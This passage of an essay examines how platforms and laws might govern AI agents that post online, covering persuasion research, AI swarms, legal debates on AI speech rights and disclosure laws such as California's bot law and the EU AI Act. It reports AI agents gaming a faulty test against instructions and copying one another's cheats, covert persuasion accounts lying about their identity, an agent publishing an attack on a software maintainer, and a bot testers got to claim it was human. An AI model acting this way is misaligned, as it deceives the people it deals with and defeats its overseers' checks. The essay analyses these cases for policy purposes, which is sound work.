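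A conduct rule aimed at persuasive power would be hard to write. The Zurich accounts together averaged about 15 comments a day, too few for any sensible posting limit to catch. A forum could impose short replies and long pauses on everyone, but a 51-word ceiling would ruin r/ChangeMyView, where people come for long arguments. Even the slowed-down AI matched coached champions, who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary participants. There is also no good evidence for singling out personalised messages. These did barely better than generic ones in Zurich, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes other research on personalisation as conflicting.

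Forums don't restrict world-champion debaters, and skill at arguing is a poor reason to restrict an agent. The Zurich accounts did wrong by lying about who they were. A ban on invented life stories can apply to everyone, but a duty to disclose that an account is run by an agent necessarily depends on who is speaking. The persuasion studies strengthen the case for disclosure, because readers may want to know that an account that made 37 claims in 15 minutes did not have to research them.

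### Coordination

One operator can also make many agents look like many people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call this a malicious AI swarm in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). By their definition, the agents in a swarm keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied words, adapt to people's responses as they go, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets were easier to spot because they repeated fixed messages on a schedule.

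The article's claims about swarms are mostly forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to fake a consensus across communities that normally disagree, to harass journalists and politicians with abuse that looks spontaneous, and to test thousands of messages an hour. They call these predictions "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. Their best-measured example is a human-run operation in 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter under false identities. But 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Swarms would be cheaper and more adaptable but would still have to reach people, which was also the main obstacle for the covert chatbot.

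Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to police coordination and the origin of posts instead of judging whether each post is true. They propose continuously monitoring for patterns that independent users would be unlikely to produce, and publicly auditing the results. This is a conduct-based rule, and they admit that real campaigns can produce the same patterns. If the council announced its bus cuts on a Monday morning, three hundred residents might post within the hour, many copying phrases from the same leaflet. Three hundred agents posting at staggered times in different words could easily look more independent than the residents.

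The three hundred residents each want the buses, whereas the agents may all represent one person who does. A platform should forbid anyone to present several accounts as independent people when one person controls them all. This rule would apply equally to a human who runs the accounts by hand. Residents could still organise, and an operator could still run several agents openly. Agents make the offence much easier to commit and harder to detect, which is a reason to spend more on enforcement.

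That rule assumes someone is in control. Agents might also start breaking rules together without anyone having planned it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found evidence of this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve coding problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. Their instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass that test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that could see their teammates' submissions, the cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work.

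Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Within three further rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%.

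None of these experiments involved public speech, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheating did not always last, since every agent in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. It also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one to test, that agents would pick up harassment or invented testimony from one another's posts.

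If they did, a rule aimed at agents with a common controller would miss it, because the agents could belong to unrelated operators. Vaid's results also suggest that a platform should remove an offending post entirely, since agents copied cheats even when these were marked "rejected" in the record. Agents might likewise copy a post left up under a warning label. Vaid draws on research showing that people, too, break rules more readily after seeing others do it, so complete removal would make sense for everyone's posts. A ban on all agents would be too broad, since some models may hardly have this problem.

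### Insensitivity to sanctions

People who lie repeatedly lose the trust of others, and most of them mind. The argument that language models cannot assert anything, mentioned earlier with the false vaccine story, relies on this fact. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement follows from their view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Language models that developers have trained to be correct may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second.

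*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) breaks the second requirement into three conditions. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, and some may meet the second, because developers adjust them in response to human ratings. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third because there is little reason to believe that current ones are conscious or care about anything. To show why this condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

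Williams and Bayne accept much of this but reject the all-or-nothing conclusion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day has no reputation to protect, yet is partway to making an assertion. They place chatbots in a similar category of "proto-assertion".

The argument explains why an agent's word is worth less to a reader than a person's. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the point in everyday terms, saying that readers want people who assert something in public to stake some reputation on it. But an agent's posts can still do harm, since a false accusation can get its target fired even if, philosophically speaking, nobody asserted it. The argument also doesn't show that a platform may remove an agent's posts freely.

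The argument also requires more than a moderator needs. A platform suspends an account to stop the behaviour, and the thermometer's behaviour does improve after complaints, so the second condition would be enough for correction if a deployed agent met it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that agents pursue goals in a behavioural sense, whatever they do or don't feel, so an agent that needs its account to finish a task might learn to avoid suspension. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested their own company's enforcement system in a simulated town and found that sanctions did not change the punished agents' behaviour, though they used one model and a single agent committed most of the crimes.

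A natural reply is to sanction the agent's operator instead. Courts already do something similar with people who submit AI-generated text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions* (2025) reports on *Jarrus v. Governor*, a federal case in Michigan in which the plaintiffs filed motions containing material that ChatGPT invented. They qualified for relief from filing fees, and the judge worried that a fine might be ineffective, so she asked what they spent on AI. One of them said he paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. It made no difference that a fine could not affect ChatGPT, because the court was dealing with a named person who would mind being fined.

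The operator's exposure may not be enough to make an agent's output an assertion. Some philosophers say that a person can assert things through a machine, as a father might through a young daughter he sends to the shop. Williams and Bayne reply that someone must stand behind the words. A police department that adopts whatever its automated system writes on a traffic fine may qualify. MJ Rathbun's operator, who said he or she had not read the attack before it appeared, probably does not. This hardly matters for moderation, since a platform can hold operators responsible for what they set running even if they did not assert what it wrote.

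*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that an operator cannot supervise every act of a system that works at machine speed, so a penalty that arrives weeks later has no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next. This is true of the next post, but a penalty can change what instructions operators write, how often they check the agent and when they switch it off. It can't undo the posts that went out in the meantime, which is a reason for platforms to be able to pause an agent quickly.

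The reply fails when nobody can find the operator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a problem with punishing the agent instead. If the penalty applies to one instance of a model, the user can open a new account and start again, but a penalty on the whole model also affects everyone using it for innocent purposes. Some agents may eventually have no living operator. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might likewise seize the agent's money or order its software shut down. The comparison helps only if the court can reach something to seize, which may not be possible when the agent runs on a stranger's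 home computer.

Anonymous people can be almost as hard to punish as agents. Someone who creates an account to insult a neighbour and then abandons it loses nothing when the platform bans it. So a platform could place tighter limits on all new accounts that nobody vouches for, whether a person or an agent runs them. Still, many anonymous people come to value their accounts, and a warning gives them a chance to behave better, whereas a warning sent to an unattended agent may reach no one.

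This difference justifies separate penalty rules for agents, such as freezing an agent's account at the first serious breach. If the account stays frozen until its operator responds and changes the agent's instructions, an operator who values the account has a reason to come forward. Other operators will open a new account unless accounts are expensive or hard to get.

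## Whose right to free expression is at stake

Nobody has a constitutional complaint if GitHub freezes an agent's account under its own terms. But if a state legislature ordered GitHub to freeze the account, someone could challenge the order in court as a restriction on free expression. The court would then have to decide whether the right at stake belonged to the agent, its operator, its developer, or the people who want to read its posts.

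In the United States, whose right is at stake largely determines how hard the law is to defend. When a law restricts protected speech because of what it says, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Courts apply an easier test to a law that burdens speech only indirectly, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers.

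Some speech, such as fraud and true threats, gets no protection. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) points out that the same is true when AI produces it. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) agrees that defamation law and the other established exceptions still apply. The dispute is therefore about posts that would be lawful if a person wrote them, such as the argument for bus subsidies.

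### The agent

*Siri-ously?* (Massaro and Norton, 2016) makes the best-known case for giving AI systems speech rights of their own. It considers future machines so self-directed that people could no longer attribute the output to a human creator. Scholars often defend free speech because it helps people find the truth and supplies the ideas from which they build a democratic culture, and a machine's speech could do the same. Free speech also respects the speaker's autonomy, though this would matter only for a machine with something like desires or emotions.

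Massaro and Norton found surprisingly few obstacles in existing law to protecting an AI speaker. *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, their sequel with Kaminski, remarks on the "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of First Amendment doctrine. But Massaro and Norton acknowledge that an argument based on benefits to human listeners also gives governments a reason to regulate AI speech for those listeners' sake.

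Wu had taken a more sceptical view in *Machine Speech* in 2013. He points out that a car alarm is a computer program that decides when to send a message everyone understands. If that were enough for constitutional protection, car alarms would have it. Wu thinks courts avoid this result by withholding protection from communication that is mainly functional. For example, they don't treat a courier or a telephone company as the speaker of the messages it carries. He separates communication tools, which either help someone else communicate or perform a task for the user, from speech products such as blog posts and video games, which convey a speaker's ideas or contain material that someone consciously selected.

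Wu also thought it highly unlikely that computers had speech rights of their own. He compared them to Blackie, a cat whose owners had trained him to say "I love you" and asked people who enjoyed it for donations. When a city demanded a business licence, the owners complained that this infringed Blackie's free speech. A federal appeals court replied that Blackie was not a person and could speak for himself anyway.

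Agents don't fit neatly into Wu's two categories. An agent that books flights is plainly a tool. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh looks like a speech product because it is a blog post, but if the operator's account is true, it didn't convey any human speaker's ideas and nobody selected its contents.

In *Let's Get Real*, Garvey (2022) argues that some types of AI are eligible for protection. According to Brown, Wu objects that machines cannot identify with the information they handle, and Garvey replies that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Garvey draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral judgement, which suggests that much of what people say comes from unconscious emotion. The law protects an angry outburst even if the speaker never thought about it.

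Brown answers that people can reflect on what they say, and endorse it or take it back, even when they don't bother to. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that AI systems can do this. A model can produce the words of an apology without having reconsidered anything, so the apology that appeared under Rathbun's name doesn't show that they can.

Some philosophers rule out rights for AI on more basic grounds. Brown sets out an argument by Basl and Bowen that only a being whose life can go well or badly can have rights, that this requires consciousness, and that AI is not conscious. He notes that the last premise is uncertain, because theories of consciousness conflict and nobody knows how to test an unfamiliar kind of mind. One might therefore grant AI some rights as a precaution, or grant it rights to protect others, as the law does with companies. Still, Brown sees little point in a speech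 right for something without interests of its own.

Even if an AI system were conscious, it would not automatically have a right to speak. A dog can suffer, which is a good reason to forbid cruelty to it, but it has no obvious interest in free expression. Supporters of speech rights for AI agents would have to show that censorship in particular is bad for the agents.

A simpler obstacle to AI speech rights in American law is that having something valuable to say does not by itself give a speaker First Amendment protection. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, observes that everything Massaro and Norton say about AI is also true of Belgians, who have ideas, seek the truth and value their autonomy. Yet the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights.

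Salib adds that giving AI rights would raise problems that no earlier extension of rights did. The government may not restrict some speakers just to even out how much everyone says, and that rule would be hard to keep if one speaker could make unlimited copies of itself. Under current law, an agent has no claim of its own, so any challenge to a law has to rest on a human's rights.

### The operator

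The operator of an AI agent usually has free speech rights, but it can be hard to tell whether the agent's posts count as the operator's speech. Sunstein thinks the answer is easy when someone prompts a chatbot for criticism of the president and the government forbids it, because the AI is the person's instrument and the law therefore restricts a person. He is much less sure about a machine that acts independently. He writes that the government probably would not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights by silencing his monster.

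Salib draws the line earlier. A user who asks for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo does not know what the poem will say and may disagree with it, so the poem is not yet the user's speech. AI-written text becomes the user's speech if the user adopts it, for example by reading a slogan and then posting it. By this standard, people who approve each message their assistant drafts are speaking for themselves. Rathbun's operator, who claimed not to have read the attack beforehand, had not adopted it when it appeared.

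Salib's view is less convincing for an agent with narrow instructions. Suppose a resident tells an agent to argue every day for restoring the bus subsidy, gives it the council's figures and forbids it to discuss anything else. The resident cannot predict the exact wording but knows what the posts will argue and agrees with it, much like a politician who gives a spokesperson a list of talking points. Salib says even very careful prompting cannot limit a model to the user's own message, which is true of individual sentences but often false of the overall message. A ban on such posts would restrict the resident's speech, unlike a ban on posts like Rathbun's, which its operator neither wrote nor foresaw.

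Operators also have an interest in using agents as tools, whatever the agents write. Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to the means of speaking, such as loudspeakers and theatres. Courts often apply intermediate scrutiny to laws on such tools. Under that test, a law must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and its restrictions must fit that aim reasonably closely. A law limiting every agent to 200 posts a day would have a fair chance of passing. A law forbidding agents to discuss abortion is harder to defend, because it targets a subject.

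### The developer

Developers usually base their claim on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social networks could moderate users' posts, and both states accused the networks of discriminating against conservatives. Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own guidelines to decide which posts to display and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices.

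In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) concedes that the Court did not strictly need this reasoning. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered the full range of the laws' applications. But a majority joined the explanation and meant it to guide those courts. The decision continues a trend described in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, which argues that since the 1970s the Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. That trend helps platforms and developers more than it helps readers.

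Barthold argues that an AI company is an editor too, because it selects training data and decides what its models should refuse. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. The public blamed Google, which changed the system. Barthold takes this as a sign that people see a model's output as the product of its developer's choices. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), which Brown quotes, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson similarly say that developers train models to encourage some content and inhibit other content, even though the models also produce plenty that the developers would reject.

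Salib thinks that last concession defeats the argument. Developers build general-purpose models to be able to say almost anything, mostly on subjects the developers know nothing about. Parents shape their children too, but nobody treats a child's remarks as the parents' speech. He also thinks it doesn't matter that the developer is a company. A company has speech rights so that its owners and employees don't lose theirs by working through it, and if none of them is speaking through the model, the company has no speech to defend.

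Both arguments are persuasive, but about different laws. If Congress required every model to praise the president, it would be dictating how developers design their products, and *Moody* would support their objection. A developer would have a weaker objection to a state law limiting what agents may post on public forums. Rathbun ran on models from several companies. None of those companies chose to criticise Shambaugh, and it is hard to imagine any of them defending the post as its own editorial message.

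*Moody* also contains the main argument against developers and operators. Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about platforms that moderate with AI. If people decide to exclude posts supporting a particular candidate and software carries out that decision, she thought the First Amendment would probably protect the decision. But she asked whether any human with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what that means. She did not answer the question, and a concurring opinion does not bind other courts.

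*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot playing a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company that ran the chatbot, and the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused in 2025. She doubted that a human expressive choice lay behind the chatbot's words and was "not prepared", at that early stage, to hold that they were speech. The parties later settled, so the case never produced a definitive answer (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

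*Garcia* is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts need not follow. AEI objects that Barrett was asking about removing other people's posts, whereas Conway's case concerned newly generated words. Barthold complains that judges have treated Barrett's questions as conclusions, and he lists two more 2025 decisions that he thinks made this mistake, one from a federal appeals court. His complaint is fair, but those decisions also show that her distinction is gaining influence. The distinction is more pressing for agents, because most operators run them to avoid making every choice themselves.

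### Readers and listeners

People can have a right to receive speech as well as a right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), Corliss Lamont wanted to receive an issue of *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. A federal law let the Postal Service withhold foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement because it limited the addressee's First Amendment rights.

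*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) arose after American academics invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak in the United States. The law barred advocates of communism from getting visas unless the Attorney General granted a waiver. He refused, saying Mandel had gone beyond the stated purpose of an earlier visit. The Supreme Court accepted that Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter and that the academics had an interest in hearing him, but it upheld the refusal.

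Sunstein takes from *Kleindienst* the principle that listeners can have rights even when the speaker has none. He imagines a law that reads "No bot may speak ill of the president." The bot has no rights, and if it runs by itself, perhaps the law doesn't violate its creator's rights either. But he thinks it would be "abhorrent" to let the government control an important source of speech, and that readers' rights are a good basis for stopping it. According to Brown, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson agree, arguing that restricting AI output about abortion or climate change would keep people from hearing arguments they might find persuasive.

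Salib reads the same case as evidence that a pure right to listen is weak. The Court did not apply strict scrutiny and accepted a legitimate reason given in good faith. Sunstein attributes this leniency to the immigration setting, since courts defer to the government on who may enter the country. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court treated a foreign union organiser's words as protected speech when the government tried to deport him. That was also an immigration case, but the speaker was already in the United States and had rights. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. He concludes that governments should be able to restrict AI output for any legitimate reason that is not a pretext.

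These cases support Salib less firmly than he suggests. Courts give unusual deference to prisons and immigration officials, so *Kleindienst* and *Pell* reveal little about an ordinary law on what adults may read at home. *Lamont* is closer to such a law, and the listener won that case. Salib explains it as a privacy case, because the card forced people to identify themselves as readers of communist material. That was part of the problem, but the Court described the right at stake as the addressee's right to receive the magazine.

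His test might also allow too much censorship. The law in *Kleindienst* excluded people for their political views, and it survived. A government could claim that banning AI criticism of the president prevents deception, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it. Wu writes, however, that in nearly any case an illicit motive to censor can trigger First Amendment review, even if the Constitution would not otherwise cover the communication. Judges could use this principle to strike down the ban without deciding whether a bot is a speaker.

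Most writing about listeners concerns chatbots, whose users ask for an answer, but agents often post where nobody asked them to. *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), which Barthold cites, protected a Jehovah's Witness distributing leaflets door to door, because each householder, not the town, should decide whether to receive one. The same reasoning would protect people who want to follow an agent's blog, but it gives the agent no right to a stranger's attention. A law letting people block all messages from agents would therefore leave the choice to listeners, while a law banning agents' blogs would take it from them.

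### A speaker threshold

Many scholars doubt that machine-learning output is speech, but Austin and Levy pointed out in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that none had suggested a workable way to distinguish speech from non-speech. In 2026 the blog of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published a proposal borrowed from copyright law. Courts would first ask whether a human had expressed anything through the output, and only then decide how much protection it deserves.

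The test has two factors. The first is how much and in what way a human contributed. In a 19th-century case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde, a printing company that had copied the picture argued that the camera had made it. The Supreme Court ruled for the photographer, who had arranged the pose and chosen the costume. But someone who only describes what a work should look like is not its author. The second factor is predictability. A brush in an image editor does what the artist expects, but a prompt can produce something the user could not have foreseen.

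The Knight proposal works through four examples:

- A journalist writes an opinion piece and uses AI to tighten the prose and check the grammar. She passes, because the argument is hers and the tool's effects are predictable.
- An artist tries hundreds of prompts, chooses among the results and arranges them into one work. Only the selection and arrangement pass.
- A campaign worker sets a swarm of agents to write, post and refine thousands of messages. This fails, because she contributed nothing to any particular message and could not have predicted them from the goal she set.
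- A fake local news operation publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day with token human review. A court would presume that it fails unless its reviewers had made real editorial choices.

To avoid discouraging people who write with AI, the proposal would presume that someone is the speaker once they produce ordinary evidence of their contribution, such as drafts or chat logs, unless their opponent shows that the human role was too slight. It would presume the opposite for output that appears faster than anyone could supervise, or that follows entirely from a broad command.

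Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh would fail on both factors if the operator told the truth, because none of the operator's instructions concerned Shambaugh and nobody could have predicted the post from them. The account's 59 hours of continuous activity would also count against the post.

The result is less certain if the operator ordered the attack. The post would then have been more predictable, but giving an order resembles describing what a work should look like, which does not make someone an author. An operator who read and approved the text would have a better claim, and a person who was only posing as an agent would easily pass the test. To prove any of this, the operator would need to produce the logs and might lose their anonymity. Failing the test would make it easier for the government to defend a law restricting such posts, but would not itself make the post unlawful.

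### Objections to the threshold

Barthold thinks any test based on human choice is unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion in the library. A newspaper editor might choose an article by tossing a coin, and Barthold thinks judges should not have to investigate whether the coin toss was expressive enough. He would ask only whether the finished product is expressive, provided a human made some choice at some point.

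The Pollock example is a weak objection to the Knight proposal. Pollock saw each canvas before exhibiting it, so choosing which ones to show would be enough to meet the proposal's test, much as a librarian chooses books. Barthold's coin toss is a better objection, because editors often don't understand their own reasons. But his own test has the problem that Wu found with car alarms. Somebody designed the alarm, and everyone understands its message, so Barthold would need another reason to exclude it from protected expression.

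His argument from *Hurley* (1995) is stronger. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the right of the organisers of a Boston parade to exclude an LGBT group, even though they let almost everyone else march and had no single theme. A speaker can therefore be protected even when it combines many voices without controlling what each one says. An operator running a varied group of agents might claim the same protection. The comparison is imperfect because the marchers were people with messages of their own, but *Hurley* makes it risky to assume that operators lose protection when they control their agents loosely.

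Lyons denies that courts have ever required a human author. In 2011 the Supreme Court protected violent video games, although players shape what happens and no writer determines each exchange in advance. A defender of the requirement can reply that the studio wrote the characters and the rules and knew roughly what a player would encounter. That reply becomes harder to defend as games use AI to improvise dialogue.

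The predictability factor has also attracted criticism. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* summarises an article by Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam, who argue that developers deliberately build randomness into their models, so an unpredictable output still carries out a human design. This proves that someone chose to have varied outputs, but not that they chose the content of any particular one.

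The weakest part of the proposal is the comparison with copyright. If a court denies copyright to an AI-made picture, everyone can still look at it and copy it, but if the court denies it free speech protection, the government may be able to suppress it. Authorship is also the wrong test for who counts as a speaker. A campaign exercises its freedom of speech when it prints a leaflet written by a freelancer, whether or not it counts as the author, and so does someone who reprints a century-old essay.

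The proposal also gives listeners little weight, on the grounds that earlier cases on the right to listen involved human speakers and that *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) requires listeners to identify specific speech they were prevented from receiving. That requirement would stop someone from suing over a general wish to hear from AI, but a subscriber to a banned agent's newsletter could meet it. The two factors would work better as a test of whether the operator is speaking, with listeners' rights considered separately.

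### Outside the United States

American arguments about AI speech depend heavily on sorting people and posts into protected and unprotected categories. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) introduces an article by law professor Evelyn Aswad that turns to international law instead. The main global rule is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, which gives everyone the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers and through any media they choose.

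Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers, though it does not mention seeking information. Both treaties name receiving information as part of the right, so a reader does not have to derive it from court decisions like *Lamont*. An operator could also argue that an agent is a chosen medium. Neither treaty mentions machines, and the word "everyone" is a poor basis for giving an agent rights of its own. Brown reports that the legal scholar Marco Bassini sees no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content from constitutional protection.

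The treaties differ from American law mainly in how they treat restrictions. Under both treaties, a government must base a restriction on law, pursue one of the listed aims and show that the restriction is necessary. The aims in Article 19 are protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Article 10 has a longer list that includes preventing crime and protecting the authority of the courts. It also lets states license broadcasters.

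Suppose a country banned agents from discussing elections to stop operators from faking public support. A court applying either article could accept that aim but ask why a ban on undisclosed networks of accounts would not be enough. It could also give less weight to a post that no human wrote or read in advance, without ruling that the post is not speech. This approach suits agents better than an all-or-nothing threshold because operators' involvement varies so much, but it makes it harder for speakers to predict what a court will allow.

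The Convention and the Covenant are also enforced differently. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against the Convention's member states. The United Nations committee that hears complaints under the Covenant issues opinions that states often ignore. The United States ratified the Covenant on the understanding that its courts would not enforce it directly.

### Why platforms may set stricter rules

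None of these rights binds a private platform. The First Amendment restricts Congress, and courts have extended it to state and local authorities. Article 10 refers to interference by public authority, and the Covenant binds the countries that joined it. A platform can therefore ban all AI agents, even harmless ones, unless an ordinary law or its own contract forbids this. Companies may adopt the human rights standards voluntarily, and Meta's Oversight Board applies them when it reviews removals.

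In the United States, platforms can invoke their own right to free expression. If a state required social networks to treat agents exactly as they treat people, the networks could cite *Moody* and argue that the state was overriding their editorial choices. But the government cannot use a platform to suppress speech that it could not lawfully suppress itself. If officials threatened to prosecute GitHub unless it deleted agents' criticism of the governor, a court could treat the deletions as government censorship.

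Some philosophers think large platforms have a moral duty to respect free expression even where the law doesn't require it. Brown quotes Matthew Kramer, who argues that such companies control public forums and must therefore follow the same principle of neutrality as a government. Brown adds that hiding a post from nearly everyone can be as serious as removing it. If Kramer is right, a platform owes this duty to people, so it would have a stronger reason to keep posts from the resident who told an agent to defend the buses than posts from an operator who never looked at what the agent wrote.

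## Laws that require an AI agent to disclose itself

A platform can decide whether agents must identify themselves, unless a law already requires it. California has had a bot disclosure law since 2019, China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's disclosure duties began to apply in August 2026. These laws differ most in who must comply. That matters for agents like MJ Rathbun, whose operator appears to have run it as a private project.

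### California's bot law

SB 1001 took effect on 1 July 2019. The statute, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity, does so to deceive them about the content of the message, and is trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

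Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the definition of a bot as an account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person, which fits AI agents as well as the spam accounts of 2018. But the law covers only bots used to sell something or influence a vote in an election, and that excludes most of the agents discussed so far. The Zurich accounts on Reddit lied about who they were, but they weren't selling or campaigning. Rathbun wasn't either, and Scott Shambaugh already knew it was a machine. Three hundred agents posing as residents to save a bus subsidy would be lobbying a council, not influencing a vote in an election. Even if the subsidy were on the ballot, their operator could argue that the agents' figures were accurate, so nobody was deceived about the content.

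A seller whose agent posts invented blender reviews is the clearest target of California's bot law. Even then, someone has to prove intent, which is difficult if the operator only told the agent to promote the product and the agent invented the customers. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* says the law gives individuals no right to sue, although regulators and plaintiffs may try to use California's unfair competition law. Public prosecutors who win under the unfair competition law can obtain up to $2,500 per violation.

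In 2025 California came close to extending the duty to every bot that could pass for a person. As introduced, AB 410 would have required a bot to disclose itself before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and never mislead anyone about what it was. This version placed the duty on the bot itself, which could not be fined. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* records amendments that moved the duty to the person using the bot, exempted bots under human oversight, and let public prosecutors seek civil penalties. The amended bill would have covered the Zurich accounts if they had run without a reviewer. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The 2026 text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2018) lists no change to the section since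 its enactment.

Other American disclosure laws also tend to cover dealings between a business and its customers. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots in trade and commerce that might lead a reasonable consumer to think they are human. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a consumer clearly asks. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, protects users of companion chatbots. None of these laws would help a volunteer who gets into an argument with a hobbyist's agent.

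### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider, usually the developer of a finished product, develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a deployer is roughly an operator acting in a professional capacity.

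Three of the duties in Article 50 matter for agents that post:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI output in a form that machines can read and detect | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
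| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

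The fullest explanation of these duties is in the guidelines annexed to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission approved their content on 20 July but delayed formal adoption until all translations were ready. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November (InfoEUROPA, *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the law firm William Fry, writing about the draft version in *Part 1* (2026), expects national authorities to follow them closely.

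#### Agents that interact with people

Article 50(1) covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. The Commission defines interaction as an exchange in which each side can respond to the other. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI may send the first message. The Commission's examples include social media bots and coding agents, so an agent that comments on a code request and argues with the maintainers needs a notice. Posting on a blog that takes no replies might not count as interaction. Rathbun's GitHub comments would fall under the duty, but the blog post attacking Shambaugh, which did most of the harm, might not.

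Because providers often can't know whom an agent will interact with once it is in use, the Commission wants them to design agents that identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to interact with a person. A label at the top of an email or a plain opening sentence would be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that people can't see, or the word "assistant" would not. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is. Instructing an agent to disclose this may not be enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a customer service bot from the company Bland AI that was instructed to say it was an AI, but testers easily got it to claim it was human.

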